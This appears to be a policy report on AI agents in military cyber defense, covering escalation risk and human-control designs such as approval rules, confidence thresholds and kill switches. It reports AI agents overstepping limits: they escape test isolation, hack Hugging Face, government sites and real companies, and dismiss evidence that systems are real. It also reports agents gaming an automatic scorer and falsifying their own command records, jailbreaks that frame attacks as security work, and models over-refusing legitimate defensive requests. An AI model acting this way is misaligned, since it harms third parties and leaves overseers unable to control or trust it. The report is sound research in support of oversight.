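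Defensive action on a power grid is a more serious matter because the effects are physical. On November 4, 2006, trained staff at a German power company deliberately switched off a line across the river Ems, an ordinary step to let a cruise ship pass safely underneath. Other lines became overloaded, the European grid split into three parts, and more than 15 million households lost power, many of them in other countries. The affected countries were partners, and their grid operators, who already worked together, restored power within about two hours. Between hostile neighbors, a similar blackout could look like sabotage. An agent would have trouble causing one for now, because current practice, as Yazdinejad and colleagues describe it, limits automated defenses to measures within the computer network and forbids them to operate physical switches or change the grid's safety equipment without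 a person's approval.

Deception gets less attention than the other measures, but it could be the most dangerous between rival militaries. A defender may plant false files to waste an intruder's time or mislead them. If an agent wrote a convincing fake plan to move troops to a disputed border, and the rival's spies stole it, their government might mobilize in response. The defender's monitoring would show nothing wrong, because no program would have left the defender's network.

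Deceiving an adversary's AI agents adds a further risk. According to Axios' *Army turns to tech giants to map out AI cyber defenses* (2026), an Army exercise explored how to lure and manipulate such agents. An agent fed false information may leave the defender's network and do harm elsewhere, such as at a hospital in a third country that it has mistaken for its target. The hospital's government would blame the state that sent the agent, and that state would have good reason to blame the state that deceived the agent.

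## How AI agents have behaved in real incidents and simulated crises

Unlike Welchia and CrowdStrike's faulty update, AI agents can look for their own way around an obstacle. In 2025 and 2026, agents broke into companies and government websites, some in other countries. The agents were working for spies or taking part in AI companies' training and tests, not guarding military networks. Their behavior is still evidence for premise 2, that some actions will rest on mistaken facts or exceed the agents' limits.

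| Case | Systems affected | Who discovered it | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese state-linked spying, 2025 | Foreign governments and critical infrastructure | Anthropic, whose AI model Claude the spies used | Anthropic disrupted the campaign |
| Australian breaches, June 2026 | Government health and crime statistics websites | OpenAI, whose agents were responsible, about two months later | OpenAI apologized and Australia began an inquiry |
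| Hugging Face intrusion, July 2026 | A platform for sharing AI models, and one other service | Hugging Face | Hugging Face removed the intruders |
| Four Claude test incidents, 2026 | Several outside organizations | Anthropic, when it reviewed old tests | Anthropic notified those affected |

### Spying with an AI agent

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a cyber espionage campaign that used its Claude model. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. *When AI Agents Attack* (Csernatoni and Pawlak, 2026) reports that Claude carried out an estimated 80 to 90 percent of the operation without human guidance and did in days what would have taken skilled people months. The hackers got past Claude's safety training by presenting the intrusions as legitimate security work.

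The agent sometimes reported passwords that turned out not to work, or secrets that were already public, so the hackers had to check its results. A defense agent that made similar errors could respond to an intrusion that had never happened, without anyone checking its claim first.

Anthropic could observe the campaign unusually closely because the hackers were using its service. Hackers could avoid such scrutiny by running an open-weight model, which anyone can download, on their own computers.

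### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. It meant to keep the agents isolated from one another and from the internet. Some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible because the specified flaw could not be used to break into the target.

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the AI evaluation organization METR, found that about 1,200 agents communicated through a message board they had created. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, though they recognized it was outside their assigned tasks. They seem to have done so mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so they could trick it into passing them.

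According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, from July 8 the agents used a flaw in an internal service that supplied them with software to gain access to the internet. They then found publicly exposed login credentials belonging to Hugging Face users. Between July 11 and 13 they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private collections of code. They also broke into a customer's account at the cloud company Modal Labs, as Baba Aissa (2026) reported in *L'agent incontrôlable d'OpenAI a frappé plus loin qu'annoncé*.

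Hugging Face discovered the intrusion itself. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), a language model that sorts the company's security alerts helped flag it. Other AI agents then analyzed more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, a job that would usually take days. The company closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials. It did this without knowing who the attacker was, which supports the case for containing an intrusion before attributing it. On July 16 the company did not know which model had powered the attack, and it learned that OpenAI was responsible only when OpenAI contacted it on July 20.

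OpenAI was slower to notice what its own agents were doing. On June 27 an alert led staff to an earlier message board, but they advised that the test could continue. After another alert on July 5, they took the compromised software service offline, and testing resumed on July 7. OpenAI did not detect the activity connected with the Hugging Face attack until July 19, six days after the intrusion ended.

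Premise 5 concerns an exchange between two states, and Hugging Face did not strike back. But the delay shows that an agent's owner can be the last party to learn what it has done. If the victim had been a military network whose agents retaliated automatically, the exchange could have continued for more than a week before the owner of the attacking agents noticed.

Some agents also falsified their own records. In about 7 percent of the transcripts that METR evaluated, some commands differed from the ones the agent had run. All the examples METR saw were small. After a military accident, however, a government might need such records to persuade a rival that its agent had acted without orders. The rival would have good reason to doubt that explanation if there was evidence that agents can alter their records.

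### How Australia reacted

The Australian breaches are better evidence of how a state reacts, because an American company's agents entered a foreign government's systems. On June 18, 2026, an OpenAI model was researching public health spending when it gained access to non-public files on a government website. Telecompaper's *Australia launches probe after OpenAI AI agent accessed govt portal* describes the site's contents as non-sensitive statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. The government had no evidence that the agent had seen personal information.

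According to Hall's *OpenAI's agent hacking Australia is a warning for governments everywhere*, OpenAI learned of the breach in August but did not tell the government until September 10, when it emailed a generic public address. Smalley and Greig (2026) reported in *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* that the agents had also breached sites belonging to a crime statistics bureau in New South Wales and the health department in Victoria.

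Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the main breach "obviously unacceptable" and promised legal consequences. Broadband Breakfast's *OpenAI's Breach of Australian Health Department Website Prompts Rebuke From Prime Minister* (2026) reports that an inquiry would examine whether Australia could charge OpenAI with a crime. The prime minister's department (PM&C) also studied reporting duties, criminal offenses and the government's crisis procedures in its *Rapid review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*.

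Albanese criticized OpenAI, rather than the US government, for both the breach and the late, careless notification. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologized for both and offered to help develop ways to disclose such incidents. The delay gave Australia a second grievance, which fits the suggestion that a quick explanation can limit a dispute.

The circumstances were unusually favorable, though, because Australia is a close US ally, the data was not sensitive, and a private company had admitted responsibility. Michael Horowitz told Hall that the two sides should be able to work things out because Australia wants OpenAI there. If an American military AI agent were found in a Chinese ministry's systems, Beijing would have no company to blame and less reason to accept that the intrusion was an accident.

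### Models that discounted signs of the real world

After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs of its own cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases in which Claude models broke into real systems, and the company later found a fourth. In each test, the model had to retrieve hidden data from a fictional target. Anthropic told the models that they had no internet access, but a setup error had given them access.

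The three models in the first report behaved differently:

- **Claude Opus 4.7** attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target. It took login credentials and gained access to a database with several hundred rows of data.
- **Claude Mythos 5** published a malicious software package on PyPI, a public library of computer code. Fifteen real systems downloaded and ran it. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from that system to get further into the company's infrastructure.
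- **An internal research model** scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it realized that the target was real.

Two of the three organizations in these cases had not noticed the activity when Anthropic contacted them, but PyPI's security systems removed the malicious package after about an hour online. An affected state could also fail to notice an agent, which would break the chain at premise 3. But the state might find the traces later, perhaps during a crisis.

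Anthropic at first mainly blamed the faulty setup, because the models often described the real internet as simulated in their written reasoning. In September 2026, after a longer investigation, it concluded instead that the models had tended to disregard or misread evidence that their surroundings were real. It also found them reckless, meaning they were willing to do harm to complete a task.

Early in the test, Mythos 5 wrote that publishing its package on the real internet would be "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution." It then decided that the internet it could see was fake, partly because it did not recognize the organizations that had issued the websites' security certificates and partly because the computers showed the year as 2026. Both the certificates and the date were genuine. When automatic scanners began to install its package, the model treated them as part of the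 exercise.

To test whether this was an honest mistake, Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the same computer outputs one at a time, without the earlier context. These copies were much more likely to see signs that the system was real. The model could therefore interpret the evidence better than it had during the task, when recognizing that the system was real would have meant giving up.

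In another experiment, Anthropic restarted the model from points within the incident and made it clearer that the environment was not simulated. The model acknowledged possible harm more often but behaved in much the same way, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

This is the most important finding for defense agents because it means more information will not always prevent a mistake. An agent in a cyber conflict will rarely have clear evidence. If its task is to stop an intruder, it may interpret unclear evidence in whatever way lets it continue, for example by treating the clinic's router as the attacker's. It might also mistake a live network for a training exercise, since developers train and test such agents in simulated networks.

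Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. It recognized that its target was a real company, but assumed that the company was part of the exercise because the names matched and the model could reach it. When Anthropic reran parts of the test with clues that nobody had authorized the attack, the model went ahead much less often. The original instructions did not state which systems were off limits, so clearer instructions might have prevented some of the harm.

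Newer models do better but still fail often. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, compared with roughly 30 percent for Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that their environment was simulated. They could do so less often in a real network, but Mythos 5 had also said it was in a simulation when it attacked real systems.

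Other organizations have seen similar behavior. Hall lists Google among the companies whose models have hacked outsiders, and CNN reported in August 2026 that a Meta model had hacked another company during a test. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate incident at the UK AI Security Institute, in which Mythos 5 took a series of unauthorized actions after the institute had deliberately given it internet access. The problem is therefore not limited to tests with an accidental internet connection.

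### How far offensive tests apply to defense agents

Most of these agents had instructions to attack something, and their developers had turned off safeguards to measure what the models could do. A defense agent would have a different goal and would normally know that its network was real. Anthropic considers the misaligned behavior in its tests unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told Claude to carry out a cyberattack.

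Agents have also behaved this way during ordinary tasks. The agent that entered the Medicare website was researching health spending. In May 2026, another OpenAI agent had to complete a spreadsheet but could not open the files it needed, so it tried to break into the internal software service to reach the internet. In both cases, the agent had a motive to go beyond its permitted access. A defense agent could have a similar motive if it kept removing an intruder who returned each time from a foreign server, because disabling the server might look like the only way to finish the job.

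The incidents also give only a rough idea of how often agents go wrong. Anthropic's first three cases involved six runs out of the 141,006 it reviewed, or about one in 23,500. At that rate, a million runs would produce about 43 break-ins. But this average is of little use for predicting how an agent will behave in a particular situation. Mythos 5 acted harmfully about 80 percent of the time in a test with no permitted solution, an open route to outside systems and mixed signals about whether those systems were real.

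An attacker may block a defense agent's permitted options, leave other routes open and plant misleading evidence. Such conditions are rare in a well-run laboratory but could be common during a cyberattack. A military that tested its agent only on ordinary intrusions might therefore see almost no failures, even if the agent would be dangerous in a crisis.

### How reliable AI is at defensive work

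The most useful measurements for premise 2 would be how often a defense agent responds to a false alarm and how often it disrupts legitimate activity. Researchers can measure these only if a test includes plenty of ordinary activity that the agent could mistake for an attack or interrupt.

In the *COHORT* experiment, 53.3 percent of the agent team's defenses fell short, some because they broke a connection and others because they failed to hinder the attack. The share that broke one of the tested connections is therefore at most 53.3 percent and could be much lower.

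In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) studied 2,390 requests for help that students had made to AI models while defending live computer systems in a US college competition. Every request was legitimate, but the models refused or gave only vague help in 12.2 percent of cases. The rate was 43.8 percent for system hardening, which means making a system more difficult to attack, and 34.3 percent for analyzing malware. The models did not refuse any requests to analyze logs.

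The models often reacted to wording that defensive requests share with offensive ones. They refused 30.5 percent of requests containing words such as "exploit" or "payload," compared with 11.2 percent of the others. They also refused students who said they had permission more often (21.8 percent) than those who didn't say so (11.6 percent), perhaps because hackers often make the same claim to get around safety training.

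These models date from 2024 and answered single questions, so the percentages do not describe current agents. But the problem persisted in July 2026, when safeguards on leading commercial models blocked Hugging Face's requests to analyze the attack on its systems. The company instead ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own computers.

An agent's refusal to break into a foreign server can reduce the risk of escalation. But refusing to strengthen the network it defends can increase that risk, because the attack does more damage and puts the government under more pressure to retaliate. The measured refusal rates are worrying because they were especially high for system hardening, which can be done entirely inside the defender's network. A military could use a model without the safeguards that cause these refusals, but that model might also be more likely to attack systems abroad.

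### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

Other researchers have tested how language models make decisions when they play national leaders. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) summarizes two studies from 2024. Rivera and colleagues found that several models tended to escalate in simple conflicts. Lamparth and colleagues found models significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated US–China crisis. Developers have since replaced the models in both studies.

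Payne had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play 21 games, totaling 329 turns, in which two models led rival nuclear superpowers. On each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the other's next move, and chose a public signal and an action, which did not have to match. The 30 possible actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

No model ever chose accommodation or withdrawal, even under severe pressure, although some reduced the level of violence. Threats led to counter-escalation more often than compliance. Models launched strategic nuclear attacks, but rarely.

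Deadlines changed the results sharply. Against the other models, GPT-5.2 lost all four of its games without a deadline but won six of eight with one. Claude won all six of its games without a deadline but only two of six with one. Payne describes one model that seemed passive in open-ended games but became willing to use strategic nuclear weapons when a deadline meant defeat. The samples are small, but they show why testing a model without time pressure may not reveal how it acts under it.

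The design of the games may have discouraged compromise. Every game ended with a winner, and 86 percent ended in a knockout. In a real dispute, both governments can gain by backing down, and a leader who withdraws may remain in office.

A larger study from August 2026 had less alarming results. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked eight models to recommend actions in 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. Each escalation question offered five choices: not escalating, threatening conventional force, using conventional force, threatening to use nuclear weapons, or using them. Every model answered each version of a question five times.

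The models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8 to 23 percent of their answers on escalation, and nearly all of these were threats. Gemini recommended nuclear use more often than the other models (1.9 percent of its answers), but it also chose no escalation more often (58 percent). The contrast with Payne's results suggests that the setup strongly affects how models behave. A model that advises restraint when answering a single question may behave differently after many turns against a rival that has threatened or deceived it.

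The answers were also inconsistent. All five answers matched on only 43 percent of the escalation questions, although the researchers changed only the order of the choices. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. Three models chose them more often when the researchers added sentences describing a threat to the state's survival and raising the possibility of a nuclear strike.

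### Whether a simulated leader resembles a network defender

The percentages from these studies do not apply to defense agents. A model playing a president chooses among diplomacy, invasion and nuclear weapons, whereas a defense agent decides whether to isolate a laptop or block an address, and its decisions may never take a foreign government's reaction into account. A model that never surrenders in a nuclear game could still leave a foreign server alone.

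The studies are more relevant to models that advise officials. After a serious intrusion, a defense ministry might ask a model to suggest responses within minutes. The model's answer could depend on the wording of the question, the country it was advising or chance. A minister who saw only one answer would not know that the same model might recommend something milder if asked again.

Inconsistency would also make it harder for a rival to learn the limits of an autonomous agent. But Jensen and colleagues used a setting that lets a model's answers vary. A military could choose a more predictable setting, and it could also limit the agent to a short list of approved responses.

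Aggressive behavior in these simulations is a concern even if the models could probably tell that no one would die, because models may not reliably know when they are in a simulation. Mythos 5 repeatedly described real systems as simulated while it attacked them, so a model that is reckless only in simulations could still do harm outside them.

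## Which forms of human control the evidence supports

Mythos 5 misread its surroundings and went on attacking, so a military cannot count on an agent to notice its own mistakes. People have to limit it from outside. They can use five designs, alone or in combination:

| Design | How it works | Premises it can weaken | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of every action | A person agrees to each response before it happens | 1, 2, 3 and 5 | Needs too much time and staff |
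| Supervision with a veto | The agent acts unless a person objects | 2 and 5 | People miss errors or object too late |
| Pre-authorized classes of action | The agent acts alone only within a list of permitted actions | 1 and 3, partly 2 | Many permitted actions can add up |
| Confidence thresholds | The agent acts alone only when it is sure enough | 2 | Confidence can be misplaced or manipulated |
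| Stop and undo controls | A person halts or reverses the agent's actions | 5, partly 4 | Effects abroad are often irreversible |

A state that finds a rival's agent in its systems does not see the human controls behind it. A control therefore addresses premise 3, that the affected state reads the action as hostile, only if it keeps the agent out of foreign systems.

### Approval of every action

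If an agent on a large military network proposed 5,000 actions a day, and a person needed three minutes to check each one, checking them all would take 250 hours a day, or about 31 eight-hour shifts. These numbers are invented, but they show the scale of the problem. Security staff are already scarce, and *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (Lazer, Aryal and colleagues, 2026) puts the worldwide shortage at nearly four million people.

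Attackers would also gain from the wait. Gen. Thomas Hensley, who commands the US 16th Air Force, told a conference that AI agents now need only "minutes and seconds" to do reconnaissance and write attack code, which once took months or years, according to Air Combat Command. He was describing how quickly an attack can be prepared, not how quickly it spreads. If malware disabled 20 computers a minute, it would disable 60 during a three-minute check.

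Requiring human approval for every action would prevent many mistakes if the reviewers were careful. But approval is better suited to rare, serious decisions than to routine ones, which tend to exhaust reviewers.

### How well people supervise machines

Supervision with a veto takes less time because the agent does not wait for approval, but the supervisor has to spot errors while the agent keeps working. An agent that takes 5,000 actions a day acts every 17 seconds on average, so it takes about ten more actions while the supervisor spends three minutes reviewing one.

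Soldiers had this kind of difficulty with the Patriot air defense system during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Patriot missiles shot down a British Tornado jet in March, killing two people, and a US Navy jet in April, killing its pilot. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, trace the accidents partly to failures in automatic tracking and in the equipment that tells friendly aircraft from enemy ones. Human errors also contributed, and standard practice favored the automatic settings. Trained operators were at the controls but did not catch the software's mistakes.

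Horowitz and Kahn also ran an experiment on automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine more than its reliability justifies. They recruited about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants decided whether an aircraft in a picture belonged to their own military or an adversary's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they had seven or ten seconds to judge each of ten more aircraft.

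After most of these judgments, participants received advice from an AI program or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right and whether they described the adviser as thoroughly tested or still in training.

Participants changed 23 percent of their answers after receiving advice. If half the advice was wrong, it probably contradicted their first answers about half the time, so they may have changed their answers in almost half of the disagreements.

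People with a moderate background in AI were the most likely to follow its advice. Their predicted chance of changing an answer after AI advice was 25 percent, compared with 20 percent for people with the least background and 16 percent for those with the most. US Army Cyber Command planned to teach its workforce the fundamentals of AI and what it can and cannot do, according to AFCEA's *The 'Delicate Dance' of Balancing Speed, Scale and Risk in Agentic AI*. A short course on these topics might make supervisors trust AI more without making them better at finding its errors.

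The experiment measured how often participants changed their answers rather than how often they made mistakes, and changing an answer is sensible when the advice is right. Participants also averaged only 2.65 correct answers in the five practice rounds, hardly better than guessing, so they had good reason to accept help. Experienced network defenders might trust their own judgment more.

People can also err by trusting their own judgment too much. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) ran an online fact-checking experiment in which participants gave the AI's predictions too little weight, mainly because they overestimated their own information. But participants also put in less effort when the AI was confident. An officer might look less carefully at a request to disable a foreign server if the agent reports 99 percent confidence.

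#### Alert fatigue

A warning is useful only if someone acts on it, and people may fail to act because of alert fatigue, the loss of attention that follows a long run of false or trivial warnings. Alert fatigue may have contributed to the theft of about 40 million payment card numbers from the US retailer Target in 2013. Target's security software flagged the hackers' malware, but staff who looked at the activity decided that it did not need immediate follow-up. In June 2026, OpenAI's staff also received an alert about their agents' message board and let the test continue. Neither case proves that the staff were tired of alerts.

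Better software reduces false alarms, though often by less than test results suggest. The defense agent in *Explainable Autonomous Cyber Defense using Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Goel and Ahmad, 2026) wrongly flagged 1.8 percent of harmless activity, compared with 8.4 to 11.2 percent for three earlier systems. It detected 96.1 percent of attacks, and 99.7 percent of its alarms were for real attacks.

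Taken together, these figures imply that attacks made up about 86 percent of the test data. Attacks are much rarer on most real networks. If they made up 1 percent of activity and the agent's error rates stayed the same, the share of alarms that were right would be:

(0.961 × 0.01) / (0.961 × 0.01 + 0.018 × 0.99) ≈ 0.35

About two of every three alarms would then be false. At 11.2 percent, the worst false-alarm rate among the earlier systems, about 12 of every 13 would be false. A supervisor who saw these alarms would learn to expect the next one to be false too, which is what an attacker would want.

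### Pre-authorized classes of action

A military can make many decisions in advance by listing the actions an agent may take alone, which gives officers time to consult lawyers, engineers and diplomats. The NSA's TUTELAGE system worked roughly this way, since staff had studied each category of threat before the software blocked it. An agent has more freedom than TUTELAGE did because it chooses among the permitted actions.

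Written limits are not enough to keep an agent within its assigned tasks. OpenAI's agents recognized that Hugging Face was outside theirs and attacked it anyway. A list of permitted actions is more reliable if the agent lacks the passwords and network connections it would need for anything else. Technical barriers can also fail. The same agents found a flaw in an internal service and reached the internet. A military therefore also needs to watch for attempts to get around the barriers.

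Zhang and colleagues restrict both which actions their agent can take and the order in which it takes them. The agent cannot take a disruptive step until it has completed the required stages of an investigation. This would help prevent a common failure, in which an agent accepts an early explanation and acts before collecting evidence that might contradict it.

Permission should also depend on where the agent works. *Grand Challenges in Agentic AI for Cyber Operations* notes that agents trained by reinforcement learning are good at quick decisions such as adjusting firewall rules but have trouble with unfamiliar networks. An agent that has proved reliable at one base may need new tests before it works alone at another.

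Lohn warned that many permitted actions can add up to a provocation, so the list also has to limit how many an agent can take. Blocking a foreign address is trivial on its own, but an agent that blocked 50,000 in an hour could cut off a country. A military could allow, say, 50 temporary blocks an hour and require a person's approval for more.

### Confidence thresholds

Under a confidence threshold, an agent acts alone if its estimated chance of being right is high enough and otherwise asks a person. In the fact-checking experiment, the best policy was to automate the cases where the AI was confident and send the uncertain ones to people, along with the AI's prediction. This result is good evidence for using thresholds in routine work, where one error does about as much harm as another.

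An action abroad is different because a rare error could be extremely costly. Let c be the agent's chance of being right, H the harm from a wrong action and D the harm from waiting for approval. Acting alone is better only if the expected harm from an error, (1 − c) × H, is less than D. The agent should therefore act alone only if:

c > 1 − D/H

Suppose waiting does 2 units of harm. If wrongly isolating a laptop does 10 units, the agent should act only when it is more than 80 percent sure that isolating it is correct. If wrongly disabling a foreign military server does 10,000 units, the agent should be more than 99.98 percent sure. These values are invented for illustration. A military would need an enormous number of tests to establish that a score of 99.98 percent corresponds to one error in 5,000, and crises are too rare to provide them.

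Attackers can also manipulate the evidence behind the score. Zhang and colleagues describe hackers who disguise their work as normal activity and alter monitoring data, which can make automated defenses overreact. In their own agent, one part proposes responses to the threat, a more cautious part challenges them, and a score based partly on whether the two agree helps determine whether a person takes over. Disagreement can reveal weak evidence, but both parts could still accept convincing forged data.

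An action can also be unwise even when the agent is highly confident. An agent could be right that the dental clinic's router is relaying stolen files, but the router would still belong to a clinic in a neutral country. Confidence thresholds can reduce the factual mistakes in premise 2, but they don't affect how others react to an action based on correct facts.

### Stop and undo controls

The European Union's AI Act requires that people overseeing high-risk AI systems be able to halt them with a "stop" button or something similar. The act exempts military systems, but the idea applies equally well to them. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (Nayak, Malik and colleagues, 2026) turns the idea into more exact criteria. Its scale gives a stop control full marks only if a designated person can always use it, and half marks if it depends on a communication link that might fail.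 The scale also measures the time between when an action becomes visible and when it becomes irreversible.

They combine these criteria with three others: how well the state can understand the system, predict its actions and audit them. On a scale from 0 to 1, the best of 11 known state cyber operations scored 0.66, compared with 0.91 for a hypothetical, well-governed defensive system. The researchers chose how to weight the criteria, so the exact scores are weak evidence.

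With any overall score, there is a risk that a system will pass despite one weak control. The ability to stop the system counts for 30 percent of the total. A system with full marks for everything else and only 0.60 for its stop control would score 0.88, just above the 0.875 that the researchers require in one example. A military should therefore set a separate minimum for each control.

A stop button is less effective when an agent acts quickly. If an agent makes 100 changes a second and a person needs five seconds to halt it, it will already have made 500 changes. An undo function can then reopen connections or restore files inside the defender's own network. In a foreign network, it might repair a server, but a rival that had detected the agent would still know it had been there.

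Undoing an action also requires an accurate record of it. Some of OpenAI's agents falsified their own records, so a separate system that the agent cannot alter should keep the record.

### Project Griffin

The US Army is trying to combine several of these controls in Project Griffin. The project grew out of a half-day exercise on April 27, 2026, in which fourteen technology executives discussed an imaginary crisis in the Indo-Pacific. In the scenario, an adversary's AI attacked Army networks faster than people could respond (U.S. Army, *Army convenes industry leaders for AI tabletop exercise focused on cyber defense*, 2026). In October, the Army chose Amazon Web Services and World Wide Technology for a pilot worth $2.6 million in total (Harper, *Army taps AWS and WWT to boost AI-enabled cybersecurity initiative*, 2026).

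The software they are to help build is called the Intelligent Response and Orchestration Node, or IRON. The Army's requirements, summarized in Intelligence Community News' *Army seeks Project Griffin* and in *Army wants fast AI cybersecurity agents that won’t run up token costs*, describe roughly this sequence:

1. IRON collects alerts from the Army's many sensors and tries to separate real threats from false alarms.
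2. If suspicious behavior crosses a set threshold, it examines the context and chooses a response.
3. It sends a command to a security tool the Army already uses, such as Microsoft Defender, and the tool carries it out.
4. It records every action in a service ticket, which creates an audit trail.

The commands currently cover seven functions, from temporary firewall blocks to fixing software flaws. Administrators can adjust the confidence thresholds for different levels of response. A "master kill switch" must be able to stop pending actions at the higher response levels within seconds, and an undo function must reverse commands the agents have triggered.

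For relations between states, the most useful limit on IRON is where it operates. The Army wants IRON for its own part of the military network, so most of IRON's actions should have no effects outside that part. Sending commands through existing tools adds another barrier if those tools accept only permitted commands.

The kill switch is weaker than its name suggests because it is meant for actions that are still pending. The length of the delay before an action takes effect matters as much as the switch, since a supervisor has a chance to stop a serious action that waits 30 seconds but cannot stop one that takes effect immediately.

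How much control humans will have over Griffin is also undecided. In AFCEA's *The Army Seeks Solutions To Respond Agentically to Cyber Threats*, Brandon Pugh, the Army's principal cyber advisor, said that agents would respond with a human operator, or "perhaps in the future even autonomously." He acknowledged that policy and legal questions remain.

Pugh has also raised the possibility of less human involvement in wartime. Breaking Defense's *Army plans fast follow-up to AI cyber wargame with industry* reports that the Army is considering a "risk continuum" that would give agents more freedom as threats grow. The Army has good reason to do this inside its own network, because slow containment allows more damage during a heavy attack. The case is much weaker for actions abroad, because in a crisis a rival is more likely to misread an intrusion and attackers have more reason to plant false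 evidence. The Army could lower the thresholds for isolating its own computers and leave the rules for foreign systems unchanged.

That separation matters because the project has wider aims. In a statement quoted by Harper, Pugh said the Army would use AI tools to "detect, divert and deceive threat actors" and adopt agents for "network defense and disruption." Deception can mislead a rival's government even if the agent never leaves the defender's own network. Griffin's published controls are requirements rather than test results, so the pilot has not yet shown whether they work.

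### Army Cyber Command's governance board

Army Cyber Command decides task by task how much freedom its agents should have. A small group, Task Force Lexington, has been building them since April 2026. DefenseScoop's *Army cyber chief reveals AI task force building agents to ‘hunt’* reports that 17 teams of agents already search the Defense Department's network every day.

*US Army Cyber Command charts course for human-AI equilibrium* (Ceder, 2026) describes how the Army trains and supervises AI agents. Each agent gets the same work role as a human specialist, such as network analyst, and trains to the standard for that role. It practices in a sandbox, a closed environment where it cannot damage real systems. It then works on the Army's network while people watch, correct its mistakes and have it retrained. A governance board decides whether the agent may do a particular task without human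 intervention.

Lt. Gen. Christopher Eubank, who leads the command, said in October that all work was still "safeguarded human-in-the-loop." People probably approve only some of the agents' decisions, and seem to supervise the rest more generally. Ceder describes daily check-ins between the agents and human teams, and Eubank had said in August that people were both "in and on the loop."

A board that approves autonomy task by task can allow an agent to sort logs alone long before it lets one disconnect a server. It can also stop individual units from loosening the rules on their own. But its decisions can only be as good as its evidence, which has three weaknesses.

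The agents produce more work than people can easily check. Eubank said that one agent did in two days what had taken an analytics support officer six months. Even if checking that work took a tenth as long as the officer had spent doing it, a person would need more than two weeks to review it.

A clean record can also be misleading. *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (Lawrence, 2026) quotes Eubank as saying that none of the agents "have strayed to this point." By the rule of three, 1,000 independent actions without a serious error would be compatible with an error rate of up to 0.3 percent, which could mean 15 serious errors a day if agents took 5,000 actions. The record also comes from ordinary conditions, and the 2026 incidents show that agents can behave much worse when their permitted options run out.

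Retraining makes past test results less relevant, because an agent that has learned from a mistake may have changed in other ways too. The board would need to repeat at least some tests after each retraining, including tests in which an attacker feeds the agent false information.

The command is also under pressure to move quickly. Eubank spoke of reducing the guardrails step by step, and told reporters after the April exercise that the Army would fall further behind if AI only assisted people, according to Axios. If the command wants faster agents, a board inside it may find it hard to refuse them. An outside reviewer, perhaps from the Defense Department's testing office, could check the board's decisions on the riskiest tasks.

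### Autonomy inside the network, human decisions outside it

The evidence so far suggests that an agent could act alone when an action is reversible and affects only its own network. A person would decide on any action with effects outside that network, and on irreversible actions inside it, such as wiping the only copy of a database.

This rule greatly reduces the work. If 0.5 percent of the 5,000 daily actions have outside effects, a person has to approve 25 of them, which takes 75 minutes at three minutes each. Irreversible actions at home would add some more. The result depends on how many actions need approval and how carefully people examine them:

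| Share needing approval | Actions a day | Work at 3 minutes each | Work at 15 minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 25 | 75 minutes | 6.25 hours |
| 5% | 250 | 12.5 hours | 62.5 hours |
| 20% | 1,000 | 50 hours | 250 hours |

With 25 requests a day, one officer could spend 15 minutes on each and still finish within a shift. Requests would arrive in bursts during an attack, but most could wait, because the agent would already have isolated the infected computers.

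The rule weakens premise 1 by limiting outside effects to those a person has approved. It also weakens premise 5, because if a defender's agents send nothing across the border, the defender's feedback gain is zero and the automated exchange ends. Agents would still make mistakes at home, but these would seldom involve another state. A person can also consider the legal conditions for a countermeasure, including questions of state responsibility that can't be settled by a confidence score.

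Requiring human approval for actions abroad works only if the agent treats no reply as a refusal. In the NATO workshop's design, the agent acts without the operator when the link is down or time is short. That is reasonable for isolating a laptop, but for an action abroad it would let an attacker remove human control by jamming the link.

#### Shared clouds blur the boundary

Militaries often keep data on computers that a commercial company owns and other customers use. A military may control its own accounts on such a computer but not the computer itself. If its agent shuts down an infected account, the effect probably stays within the accounts the military controls, but blocking an address that hundreds of customers share also affects the other customers.

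Ownership is therefore a poor test, and the military should instead ask who would lose service. It could list the accounts, machines and connections that its agent may change without approval, and send any other change to a person. Some of those changes would be harmless, but the table shows that even ten times as many requests would take only 12.5 hours a day to review, at three minutes each.

Some actions with minor outside effects would have to remain automatic, because almost any firewall block could inconvenience somebody abroad and a person cannot approve thousands of them. A sensible exception would let agents block a limited number of individual addresses for a short time, with each block expiring automatically. Blocking a whole cloud company or rerouting another country's traffic would still need human approval.

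#### Approval can become a formality

People may approve requests without thinking, particularly if the agent is usually right, and their approval then prevents fewer mistakes. If 1 percent of the 25 daily requests are serious mistakes, the agent makes about 91 a year. A reviewer who catches half of them lets about 46 through, while one who catches 90 percent lets about 9 through.

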